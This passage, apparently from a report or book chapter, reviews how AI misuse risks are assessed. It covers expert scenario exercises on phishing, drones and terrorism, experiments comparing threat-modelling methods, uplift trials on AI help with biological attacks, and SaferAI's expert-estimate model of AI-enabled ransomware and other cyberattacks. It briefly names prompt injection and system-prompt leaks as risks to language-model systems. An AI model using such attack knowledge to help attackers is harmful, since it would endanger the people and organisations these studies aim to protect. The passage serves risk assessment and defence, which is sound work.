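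When the white paper appeared, Müller-Quade stressed that misuse doesn't have to involve hacking. In acatech's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a press release from the German engineering academy that houses the platform's office, he said that people can also use a system "as is" for a malicious purpose. His example, which is not among the seven scenarios, was a system that recognises toxins for safety reasons but that someone could use to develop more dangerous ones.

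Many ordinary security measures are useless against an employer who misuses data. Access logs achieve little if the misuser is the one who reads them, and passwords don't keep out a company that has a right to them. The white paper's technical proposals are to anonymise data at the source, delete them after analysis and collect only what is necessary. These measures are hard to combine with tools that have to recognise a worker to adapt to her.

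As an alternative, Beyerer and Müller-Quade suggest federated learning, in which each device trains a model on its own data and shares only the trained model. They argue that sensitive data then stay within the system and under the control of the people concerned. This protects against an outsider who wants to collect everyone's data in one place. But the company owns the devices, so it still controls data that never leave them. Federated learning would protect the workers only if someone other than the company controlled access to the tools.

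Measures are more convincing when people outside management can enforce them. A works agreement, which is a contract between a German employer and the works council its employees elect, can rule out individual performance monitoring before the tools arrive. Beyerer and Müller-Quade also want workers to know what data exists about them and why the company collects it. Without a works council, workers would depend mainly on data protection and labour law.

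### Endings that nobody has tested

Beyerer and Müller-Quade chose their scenarios to illustrate measures, and do not claim that the collection is complete or representative. They concentrate on technology and offer parts of a protection strategy but no overall strategy, because they think that would depend too much on the individual case.

They also report no tests of the measures. Each best case ends well because its authors wrote it that way, and they chose the defence already knowing the attack. Real defenders have to choose their measures before they see the attack.

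Anomaly detection probably benefits most from this. It appears in four of the scenarios, and the e-mail filter and the laboratory's log monitoring also work by detecting departures from the usual pattern. In the stories, alarms go off only when there is an attack. Suppose a company receives 10,000 genuine e-mails and one forgery a day, and its filter catches 95% of forgeries but also flags 1% of genuine messages. Employees would see roughly a hundred false warnings for every correct one, and after a few weeks many of them would presumably open flagged attachments anyway.

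The seven scenarios also don't reflect how common each kind of misuse is. Three are about attacks for terrorist purposes, although according to a footnote, nobody had yet observed a terrorist organisation using AI systems. Foreign states and business competitors are on the list of possible perpetrators but appear in none of the scenarios.

### The Oxford workshop

The white paper refers to three earlier exercises, whose participants focused more on what might happen than on comparing outcomes with and without protection. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reported the results of the Oxford workshop of February 2017. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with an emphasis on neglected risks. Small groups then discussed scenarios and then possible defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which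 measures seemed useful and tractable. The authors combined the notes with their own research and sent a draft to all the participants.

They considered only deliberate attacks using technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They started with general properties of AI systems and worked out how these would change an attacker's options. For example, software can do some tasks more cheaply than people, and copies of it can do many such tasks at once.

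Brundage and colleagues' main example is spear phishing, in which the attacker researches a victim and writes a personal message to obtain money or information. Such messages work better than mass mailings, but they take skilled labour. A message is profitable on average if it costs less than the probability of success multiplied by the value of a success. With invented figures of 5% and €200, that limit is €10. An hour of a criminal's time may well cost more than that, while a few seconds of computing cost less. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected personalised attacks to spread to people whom criminals had previously found unprofitable to target.

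"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" lists 19 kinds of misuse and tells four short stories. In one, Jackie manages a security robot that its manufacturer guarantees to be hack-proof. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains. She sees an advertisement for a train set and opens an infected brochure, and the attackers capture her password when she next logs in to the robot. The manufacturer's guarantee may be honest, because the attackers use Jackie's password and do not need a flaw in the robot.

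In another story, an assassin's cleaning robot follows a ministry's robots of the same make into a service lift and works alongside them until the finance minister comes into view. The robot gets in because nobody checks whether it belongs to the building. In a third story, the state misuses AI. The police arrest Avinash, who has written angry posts and bought smoke bombs for a protest, because a prediction system has flagged him.

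Brundage and colleagues said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts or a complete list. They cited a survey of attendees at the Black Hat security conference, in which 62% expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. But they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, though they noted that its use might be hard to detect.

### A ranking of crimes

In *AI-enabled future crime*, Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020) wanted to know which possible crimes deserved the most concern. They collected examples from research, news and fiction. In February 2019, they brought together 31 people for two days: 14 from universities, 10 from the public sector, including police and defence, and 7 from companies. Nearly all worked in Britain.

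Mixed groups of four to six people rated each crime on four criteria, looking up to 15 years ahead: the harm to victims or society, the profit to the criminal (which could mean terror as well as money), how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to stop. For each criterion, a group sorted the crimes into seven columns with room for 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 crimes. This saved them from long arguments about the middle of the list. It also made every rating relative, since a group had to put one crime in the "most harmful" column however harmful it thought the crimes were overall.

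Six crimes came out on top:

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Difficulty of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation with fake audio or video | High | High | High | High |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Tailored phishing | Slightly above average | High | High | High |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower | High |
| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Fairly low | High |
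| AI-written fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

Caldwell and colleagues combined the four ratings by taking the smaller of two sums, min(a + d, h + p), where a is achievability, d is the difficulty of stopping the crime, h is harm and p is profit. The first sum represents the likelihood of success and the second the damage. Taking the smaller one keeps a devastating but barely feasible crime from ranking at the top. For example, an attempt to crash financial markets with AI-planned trades scored high on harm and profit but ranked only in the middle, because the participants doubted that anyone could carry it out.

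Adding a and d is less convincing, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other. To succeed, a criminal has to both carry out the crime and get past whatever would stop it, which an attack tree would show as an AND node. For example, driverless vehicles are in the top group even though the participants expected barriers and traffic restrictions to stop them, as they do ordinary vehicles. The paper describes its weighting as only broadly indicative.

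They also suggest using the ratings to find crimes that are very harmful but relatively easy to stop, where money spent on prevention may achieve most. By that standard, driverless vehicles and attack drones would be better places to start than fake videos, which ranked first and made the headline of University College London's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

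Some of the paper's basic figures are inconsistent. Its summary gives 18 categories of crime, but its text describes 20, the number in the press release. The text refers to six groups of raters, but the caption of the ranking chart refers to five. According to the caption, crimes in the same column are of comparable concern, so small differences in rank mean little.

### Three stories about terrorists

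*Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), by the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI) and counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT), draws mainly on published material, but 27 representatives of governments, companies, universities and international organisations also discussed it at an online meeting in February 2021. Of these, 44% thought it very likely that terrorists would use AI maliciously, and the other 56% thought it somewhat likely.

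The participants also rated the likelihood of three fictional scenarios, over no specified period, from 0 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely). A bomb attack by terrorists who cross borders using morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces, scored 3.8. An attack on a country's vaccine supply scored 3.1, and a killing by drones with facial recognition scored 2.8. AI has the smallest role in the highest-rated scenario, where it helps the attackers get past a border official who only glances at the photograph. Germany had moved to ban morphed passport photographs the year before.

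The vaccine story is much longer. The terrorists have to break into a surveillance system, identify a suitable hospital manager, obtain her password, decrypt documents, spoil the vaccine unnoticed and then convince the public with a faked recording of the prime minister. If each of these six steps independently had an 80% chance of success, the whole plan would work about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Details make a story easier to picture, but each additional step that has to succeed makes it less likely, so a reader who finds the vaccine attack convincing should probably lower their estimate of its likelihood somewhat.

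UNICRI and UNCCT themselves give reasons to doubt their scenarios. Terrorists have relied on guns and explosives for more than a century because these are dependable, whereas AI projects often fail. They still recommend erring on the side of caution, and recall that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had warned of failures of imagination. Such caution is sensible for people who have to prepare for attacks, but it makes the scenarios a poor basis for estimating how often attacks will happen.

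They also suggest that terrorists may currently be more able to attack other people's AI systems than to use AI themselves. Yet in all three stories, the terrorists use AI as a tool.

### How much the experts' agreement is worth

All four groups of experts thought of using driverless vehicles and drones as weapons. The groups did not work independently, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be. Caldwell and colleagues had read Brundage and colleagues. UNICRI and UNCCT cited the British ranking and adopted the division into digital, physical and political threats from earlier literature. The white paper cites all three.

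Independence matters because the overlap between two lists can show roughly how much is missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. Suppose one team lists 20 routes of attack and another lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's routes, so its 15 may well be half of all the routes there are. That would make 30, of which the teams have found 25. If the second team has read the first team's list, however, the overlap may rise to 14. The same calculation then gives about 21 routes (20 × 15 / 14). The teams have found 21 between them, so the borrowing would make their lists look complete.

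An expert's scenario can describe a conceivable route to misuse in enough detail for someone to check it. For example, an engineer can check whether a drone stops in time, and a hospital can check whether its test results pass through the same system as its AI predictions. A collection of scenarios may still be incomplete, because even independent experts can share a blind spot. It also can't show how often a kind of misuse occurs, because the scenarios aren't a random sample of real attacks.

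The routes that get this attention depend on who takes part. Of the 36 listed participants at Oxford, 11 were affiliated with one of the two institutes whose researchers chaired the workshop, and none named a police force or government department as their affiliation. At the United Nations meeting, several participants came from companies that sell protection against cyberattacks. UNICRI and UNCCT themselves repeat a warning that consultants and other private firms may benefit from alarming accounts of terrorist technology.

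The choice of criteria has a similar effect. The participants in the British workshop gave AI-assisted stalking a low rating for harm. Caldwell and colleagues explain that it does harm its victims, but affects one person at a time and hardly scales. They also suspect that current news influenced the ratings. During the workshop, the press was reporting on a text generator that its makers thought might be too dangerous to release. The fields they list for their participants don't include victim support, and people who work with stalking victims might have objected to a definition of harm that depends so heavily on how many people are affected.

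Employers who monitor their staff appear in the white paper but not among the British workshop's crimes. Two of the white paper's twelve authors work at an institute for applied labour research.

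## Controlled experiments on methods and assumptions

Researchers can use controlled experiments to test whether a different method would reveal more entry points than expert-written scenarios do, which the scenarios alone can't show. They can also test an assumption in a scenario by having people attempt one of its steps, or a harmless equivalent, with and without an AI system.

### Precision and recall

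Researchers measure a team's work by precision, the share of reported threats that are real, and recall, the share of real threats that the team reported. They borrow both measures from the study of search engines. The number of threats reported is a poor measure because a team can raise it by adding threats that aren't real.

Suppose there are ten real ways to cheat the online shop's refund assistant, and three teams look for them:

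| Team | Threats reported | Of these, real | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 6/8 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 100% | 3/10 = 30% |
| C | 20 | 9 | 9/20 = 45% | 9/10 = 90% |

For finding entry points, recall usually matters more than precision. Ruling out a false threat takes time, but a thief may find a real one that everybody missed. Precision still matters, because team C's eleven false threats could make a developer careless, as false warnings from an e-mail filter can.

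Recall is also harder to measure, because it depends on all the threats, including any that nobody has thought of. If the shop really had fifteen weaknesses, team A's recall would be 40% instead of 60% for the same work. Nobody has the true list, so researchers have to use a substitute, such as a catalogue or a list that experts drew up.

### Attack trees and misuse cases

*Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (Opdahl and Sindre, 2009) compares misuse cases, which Opdahl and Sindre invented, with Schneier's attack trees. In two experiments with 63 students in total, each student used both methods. The students tended to find more threats with attack trees, but they liked the two methods about equally. The difference in threats found is more believable because Opdahl and Sindre had little reason to hope for it.

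However, *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) points out that the comparison did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant, so team C would beat team A no matter how many of team C's threats were false.

Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, repeated the comparison with practitioners, who also tended to find more threats with attack trees. They found more threats from the earlier stages of development with misuse cases, so a team that dropped misuse cases might miss some of those threats even if it found more in total. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) notes that the difference in one of the two comparisons was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. *A limited technical background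 is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) nevertheless cites this line of work as showing that attack trees allow better analysis, although a count of threats can't establish that.

Other experiments found even smaller differences. Scandariato and colleagues describe one in which 75 students used either misuse cases or a diagram for modelling how attackers manipulate people in a business process, with no significant difference in performance. In another, 33 students used either ordinary misuse cases or a version that also shows the structure of the system. Students found the same number of threats with both versions but significantly more protective measures with the extended one, a difference that counting threats alone would have missed.

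### What STRIDE teams found and missed

Microsoft had used STRIDE, its checklist of six threat categories, for years without publishing any figures on how well it worked. Scandariato and colleagues measured this with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. The students applied STRIDE to a digital publishing platform for newspapers, used by journalists, subscribers and advertisers, and received about 50 pages of documentation.

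In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. They had three lectures and a four-hour lab session, then about ten days to finish at home. Each team drew a data flow diagram, matched its elements to the STRIDE categories, and worked through Microsoft's checklists of possible threats for each match. Two security experts then judged the reports independently. They disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats and settled those cases by discussion.

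On average, teams reported 21.1 real threats and 4.9 false ones, and missed 38.7. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall 0.36, so the threats teams reported were usually real, but they overlooked nearly two thirds of what they could have found. Teams spent about 25 hours on the task and found 1.8 real threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

The students did not seem to realise how much they had missed, and most rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that awareness of the difficulty may lead to better results. The effect could also run the other way, since a team that searches thoroughly will notice how much there is to search.

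Three of the teams analysed the same part of the system, covering subscribers and advertisers. They had the same kind of training and the same checklists, yet they found 15, 38 and 53 real threats. Across all ten teams, those that worked longer did not find more, so time doesn't explain the gap. This spread between teams makes it hard to compare methods, since in a small experiment the best team could easily be assigned to the worse method.

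The recall figure may be too high, because the experts counted a threat as missed only if it appeared in Microsoft's checklists and applied to the system. A threat that the checklists leave out, like the handcart full of phones, could not count as missed. Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting in the two categories with the most omissions. They had the impression that the number of possible threats overwhelmed the teams.

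In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the platform that already had some security measures. Their diagrams were more than three times as large, and they spent almost three times as long. The pattern was the same, with precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31, but only one expert reviewed these reports, and four teams are too few for firm conclusions.

This study had no group that worked without STRIDE, so it can't show whether the method is better than unguided brainstorming. The third-year students' work is slight evidence that STRIDE helps. Before the STRIDE analysis, they had to write security requirements for logins and access rights, and every team assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. But by then they had also spent dozens more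 hours with the system, which might have improved their requirements anyway.

Professionals might do better than students, but perhaps not by much on a simple case. In *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security*, graduate students as a group performed about as well as security experts on a well-defined and familiar case. (A bow-tie diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other.) Experience may matter more for an AI system with new kinds of entry points, since such a system is neither well defined nor familiar.

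Adding a second team can raise recall. If two teams each find 36% of the threats and their omissions are unrelated, together they will find 1 − (1 − 0.36)² = 59%, and a third team would raise this to 74%. Real teams will gain less, because some threats are hard for everyone to find. For example, the students overlooked almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found.

### Checklists, cards and villains

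The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University compared three methods that search for threats in very different ways. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes the study, which had more than 250 participants, from novices to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either a program for aircraft maintenance or an unmanned aircraft, then learned a second method and applied it to the other system.

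The first method, STRIDE, represented the checklists. The second, Security Cards, is a deck of cards meant to prompt brainstorming about the attacker's motives, resources and methods, and about the effects on people. In the third, Persona non Grata, a team invents an unwelcome user in detail and works out what this person would do. Mead's example is Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a town. After the town turns down his job application, he decides to take revenge by releasing sewage into parks and rivers. Mike is based on a man whom an Australian court convicted of such an attack in 2000.

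Mead and the Software Engineering Institute's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* report these results:

| Method | Threat types found | False threats | Agreement between teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Depended heavily on the team | Few | Low |
| Security Cards | Almost all, across the teams together | Many | Low |
| Persona non Grata | Only some | Few | Highest |

No method led teams to report most of the valid threats. This fits the low recall in Scandariato and colleagues' study, although the participants, systems and reference list differed.

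Security Cards may have done well partly because more teams used them. In Mead's comparison, 23 teams used the cards, 17 used Persona non Grata and 13 used STRIDE. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of noticing a particular type of threat, whatever its method. The chance that at least one of 13 teams notices it is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%, while for 23 teams it is about 91%. If the researchers counted a type as found as soon as one team reported it, the larger number of teams gave the cards an advantage.

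Agreement between teams also doesn't mean they found every threat, because they can all overlook the same one. Someone who spends an hour imagining Mike's grudge will probably think of stolen radio equipment, but may never think of a stranger who attacks over the internet. A company that can afford only one team might still prefer a method with predictable gaps, because it can look for another way to fill them.

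The reference list of threat types came from professionals. Some methods led teams to report many types not on it, and Mead notes that these may be false positives or just unusual. This is a serious problem for any experiment on methods meant to encourage imagination, because a strict comparison with the list will penalize a student for thinking of a real attack that the professionals missed.

The Institute then combined the three methods. Teams brainstorm with the cards, drop any villain who is unlikely or has no realistic way in, and write misuse cases for the rest. *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) reports that a trial on a real, medium-sized project produced feedback but no general conclusions. The project's managers had asked for changes to the method, so the trial wasn't a clean test of it.

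### Finding the threats that matter

Precision and recall weight every threat equally, so a flaw that lets a thief empty the shop's account counts as much as one that reveals its opening hours early.

The number of threats a method finds does not show how important they are. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE in two industrial case studies with 15 participants from companies. In STRIDE, analysts go through the whole diagram and assess the risks at the end. In eSTRIDE, they consider the risks first and concentrate on the critical parts of the system. Both groups found the same number of threats in the time they had, but the eSTRIDE group found twice as many high-priority threats and worked out their attack scenarios in more detail. The STRIDE group found more medium- and low-priority threats.

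This is a good argument for a team with one afternoon to start with what could do the most damage. But the team might decide too early which parts are critical. In the white paper's stadium scenario, the attackers change a routine altitude value. A team that had already set aside routine updates as low-risk would not have examined it.

### Tests on a system with a language model

All of these experiments were about conventional software. In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues published *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, a case study of three newer methods designed for systems that contain AI. They applied the methods to a small company's product, which reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and uses a language model to write market reports for those customers.

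The reference list was the top ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. Nine of the ten applied to the product. The first method, an adaptation of STRIDE for AI services, covered three of them: disclosure of sensitive information, tampering with data or models, and overloading the system with resource-intensive requests. It missed prompt injection, the top risk on OWASP's list. The second method, ADMIn, looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The third is a software tool called ThreatFinderAI. Both covered prompt injection and the same three risks as the first method.

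No method covered the other five:

- weaknesses in components from outside suppliers, such as the language model itself;
- the careless use of the model's output by other software;
- "excessive agency", or giving the model more power to act than it needs;
- leaks of the system's own instructions;
- misinformation.

Someone who used all three methods would therefore have found only four of the nine. Combining methods helps when each finds things the others miss, but these three mostly miss the same things. A refund assistant that can pay out any amount is a case of excessive agency, so the online shop could have followed all three methods without ever asking why its assistant had that power.

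The study is small. The researchers applied the methods themselves, to a single product, and did not measure how many false threats each method produced. They also had to judge which OWASP category each threat matched. Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods, but only after reading a report on the results, so their high scores for ThreatFinderAI reflect a first impression. Still, one of them wrote that the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services.

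Language models may also help developers imagine harms. *Farsight* (2024), by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, describes a tool that shows developers news about related AI incidents and uses a language model to suggest who might be harmed by the application they are building. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, users were better at identifying harms on their own after working with the tool. This suggests that the tool did more than replace their own thinking.

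A model that produces ideas quickly leaves people with the work of checking them. If it lists 100 possible threats to the shop and each takes ten minutes to assess, checking them all will take almost 17 hours. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* describes a plan to test whether diagrams and language models help people tell real threats from false ones. Its review of earlier experiments on threat analysis found none that had studied how to support people in this task.

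### Testing whether a bottleneck still holds

A scenario often contains a bottleneck, a step that its writers expect most attackers to fail at. Experts often consider a scenario unlikely because of this step. They may assume, for example, that a novice could never acquire the necessary skill in time. AI could make that assumption out of date, and a randomised trial can test whether it still holds.

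Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in the scenario, at least in their skills. They randomly assign them to two groups, one with internet access alone and one that can also use an AI model, and give both the same task. Random assignment should spread talent and motivation fairly evenly between the groups, so the difference in their results is an estimate of uplift, meaning how much more people can achieve with AI than without it.

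The researchers' choice of step matters. Suppose a plan needs two independent steps, and novices succeed at the first 30% of the time and at the second 5% of the time, so the whole plan works 1.5% of the time. Perfect help with the first step would raise this to 5%, while perfect help with the second would raise it to 30%. Researchers who test only the easier step can find a large uplift and still learn little about the danger.

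OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students for an early trial, published as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The participants answered written questions, and judges scored the answers for accuracy out of ten. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

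A year later, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reported a much larger effect on written work. In a controlled trial, participants wrote plans for one part of a biological attack. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The tasks and scoring differed from OpenAI's, so the two trials don't show exactly how much the models improved.

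*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. Of the participants with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. With the models available at the time, practical work still seemed to be a bottleneck for most novices, which would limit how much a good plan could help them.

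However, the trial does not show that the models were useless. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. Even if ten people with AI had finished and only five without, a standard statistical test would not have ruled out chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

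Volunteers also differ from attackers. They follow a timetable and stop when the study ends, whereas a determined attacker can keep trying for months, recruit someone with experience or pay for help. But the volunteers had a legal laboratory and suitable materials, which an attacker would first have to obtain. A trial can therefore overestimate or underestimate the novices' chances, depending on which differences matter more in the scenario.

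Models change faster than anyone can run such trials. GPT-4 and the models of mid-2025 are well behind those available at the end of 2026, so a bottleneck that held in these trials may no longer hold. An analyst who assumes such a bottleneck should record which models the trial used, and treat the assumption as untested once a considerably more capable model comes out.

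## Putting numbers on scenarios with expert estimates

A trial can show how much an AI system helps people with one step of an attack. But the extra harm to expect once thousands of criminals have the same help also depends on how many of them attack, how often they try and what a successful attack costs the victim. Good records of these are rare, so analysts ask experts for estimates.

In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published one of the first systematic attempts to put numbers on AI-enabled cyberattack scenarios using expert estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage in dollars for nine scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

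### Four factors

The SaferAI team calculates the expected harm per year as

R = N × A × p × H,

where N is the number of actors, A is the number of attacks each of them attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a successful attack.

Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The gangs then do 100 × 10 × 2% × $50,000 = $1 million of damage a year. Now suppose they start using AI, which attracts new gangs, speeds up the work, gets more attacks past the victims' defences and helps the gangs find more valuable data. If these effects multiply the four factors by 1.2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2 respectively, the damage rises to 120 × 15 × 3% × $60,000 = $3.24 million a year.

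The damage has more than tripled, although no single factor has doubled. A developer that only tested whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would find a 50% increase and miss the effect of the other factors.

Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues use logarithms to work out how much each contributes. The logarithm of 1.5 is about 34% of the logarithm of 3.24, so the number of attempts and the chance of success each account for about 34% of the increase. The number of gangs and the harm per attack account for about 16% each.

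### From a scenario to an estimate

The method has six steps: choose the scenarios, break them into parts, estimate the risk without AI, find a measure of what AI can do, estimate the difference AI makes, and combine the results.

Murray and colleagues choose scenarios by first listing actors, targets and types of attack. Even short lists can give 560 combinations. They drop the unrealistic ones, such as a hobby hacker attacking a well-guarded military target, and prefer attacks that have often happened before. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over ones AI might newly make possible, but they expect novel attacks to be a fairly small part of the risk over the following twelve months.

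In the second step, the analysts split each scenario into the four factors. They then split the chance of success into smaller steps that follow the tactics in ATT&CK, such as getting in and moving on to other computers. They multiply the chances of these steps, as at an AND node in an attack tree. Experts find small steps easier to judge, but each split commits the analysts to a particular route. If experts picture different routes, their combined estimates may not describe any coherent attack.

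The third step produces the baseline, which is the risk when attackers have no AI that is of real use to them. It comes from crime statistics, past cases and an expert's review. One of the nine scenarios is about ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money. A gang of about ten people uses it against small and medium-sized companies. These are the baseline estimates for three of the factors, with harm divided into two parts:

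| | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery costs | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The overall chance of success is 6.4%, the product of the chances of success at nine steps, each between 50% and 90%. Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

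Each of these numbers depends on its own series of assumptions. Murray and colleagues arrive at ten gangs by starting with 700 groups that use ransomware supplied by larger criminal organisations. They assume that 200 of these are teams of about ten people, that 40% of the teams attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw.

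The 200 attempts are a compromise between three calculations. A gang's working hours suggest 150 attempts a year, the number of successful attacks on record suggests 350, and a guess about how often a gang needs a success to stay motivated suggests 400. The last two calculations assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the 6.4% that the scenario uses, the 350 would be nearly 550. An error in one factor can therefore distort another, even though they appear separately in the formula.

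To test the review process, the SaferAI team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for them. Murray and colleagues report that he objected to all three. His objections suggest that he was reviewing carefully, but they don't show that the other nine probabilities were correct, and the team tested no other reviewers.

The fourth step requires a measure of how capable an AI system is. The team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws in software. Some of the matches between benchmarks and attack steps are poor. For example, the team used Cybench to estimate how well AI would help a gang extort a ransom, because its cryptography tasks bear on the quality of the encryption. But extortion also involves negotiation, and someone who is good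 at cryptography may still be bad at that.

### Asking the experts

The fifth step is a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss each other's figures and reasons, and then estimate again. They don't have to agree at the end. Estimating separately first makes it harder for one confident person to sway the others before they have thought about the question.

The experts had to imagine an AI system that could reliably solve a specific benchmark task and any easier one, but usually failed at harder ones. They then estimated, for example, the probability that a gang with full access to that system would get into a company's network. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

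The ransomware scenario had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates and then reconsider them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

The nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a defender of company networks, and had one human expert look for implausible answers. The team also ran the model on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with the experts'. Five instances of the same model with different job descriptions are probably less independent than five people, and their estimates did vary less than the experts' did.

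### Combining the estimates

In the sixth step, the estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others, together with the probabilities that connect them. Here, the arrows lead from the benchmark results to the factors and from the factors to the total damage. An analyst can enter a new benchmark score and get a new estimate without questioning the experts again.

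A Monte Carlo simulation then calculates the damage 100,000 times. Each time, it picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and works out the total. The results show which totals are common and which are rare.

Multiplying best guesses can mislead when the possible values are lopsided. If a scenario might involve 5, 10 or 45 gangs, all equally likely, the middle value is 10 but the average is 20. An analyst who used 10 would underestimate the expected damage by half.

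The simulation can't correct for what the network leaves out. Murray and colleagues set the probability of unlisted routes to zero for simplicity, as the online shop did when it forgot gift vouchers. They also don't link the number of actors to the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals. Because the experts estimate averages, the method probably understates the risk from rare but very large attacks.

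### What the estimates showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of 2025 than without AI:

| Attack | Actor | Risk compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by e-mail | Lone amateur | Higher (largest increase) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three criminals | Higher |
| Stealing logins to sell them | One to three criminals | Higher |
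| Overloading a company's online services | Gang of about ten | Higher |
| Ransomware, smaller company | Gang of about ten | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | Gang of about ten | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity network | Highly capable state group | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large electricity network | Highly capable state group | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top-priority state unit | Lower |

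The two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers. The language models' output included the argument that the AI tools of the time could mislead these attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues noticed that the models often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one, and that change alone lowers the average.

For quantities without a fixed upper limit, such as the number of gangs, the average is calculated as (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the limits of the range and m is the most likely value. With limits of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, the average is 13.5. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. The same proportional drop in the averages of three of the four factors would cut the estimated risk by about 60%, even if all the most likely values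 stayed the same.

No factor was consistently the most important. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, partly because the language models expected that more attacks would mean a greater risk of getting caught. Among ATT&CK's tactics, five had more influence than the rest on the change in the chance of success:

- initial access, or getting into the network;
- execution, or running malicious code there;
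- privilege escalation, or gaining more rights;
- lateral movement to other computers;
- impact, such as encrypting the victim's files.

The report's summary lists only initial access, execution and impact. Even these varied widely between scenarios. Initial access sometimes became less likely to succeed with AI, possibly for the same statistical reason as the two decreases.

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability of 70% can be multiplied by at most 1.43 before it reaches 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

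The language models came within 6% of the human experts' probabilities on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Nobody knows the true values, though, so the human experts may instead have been too pessimistic.

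### An estimate from 2025

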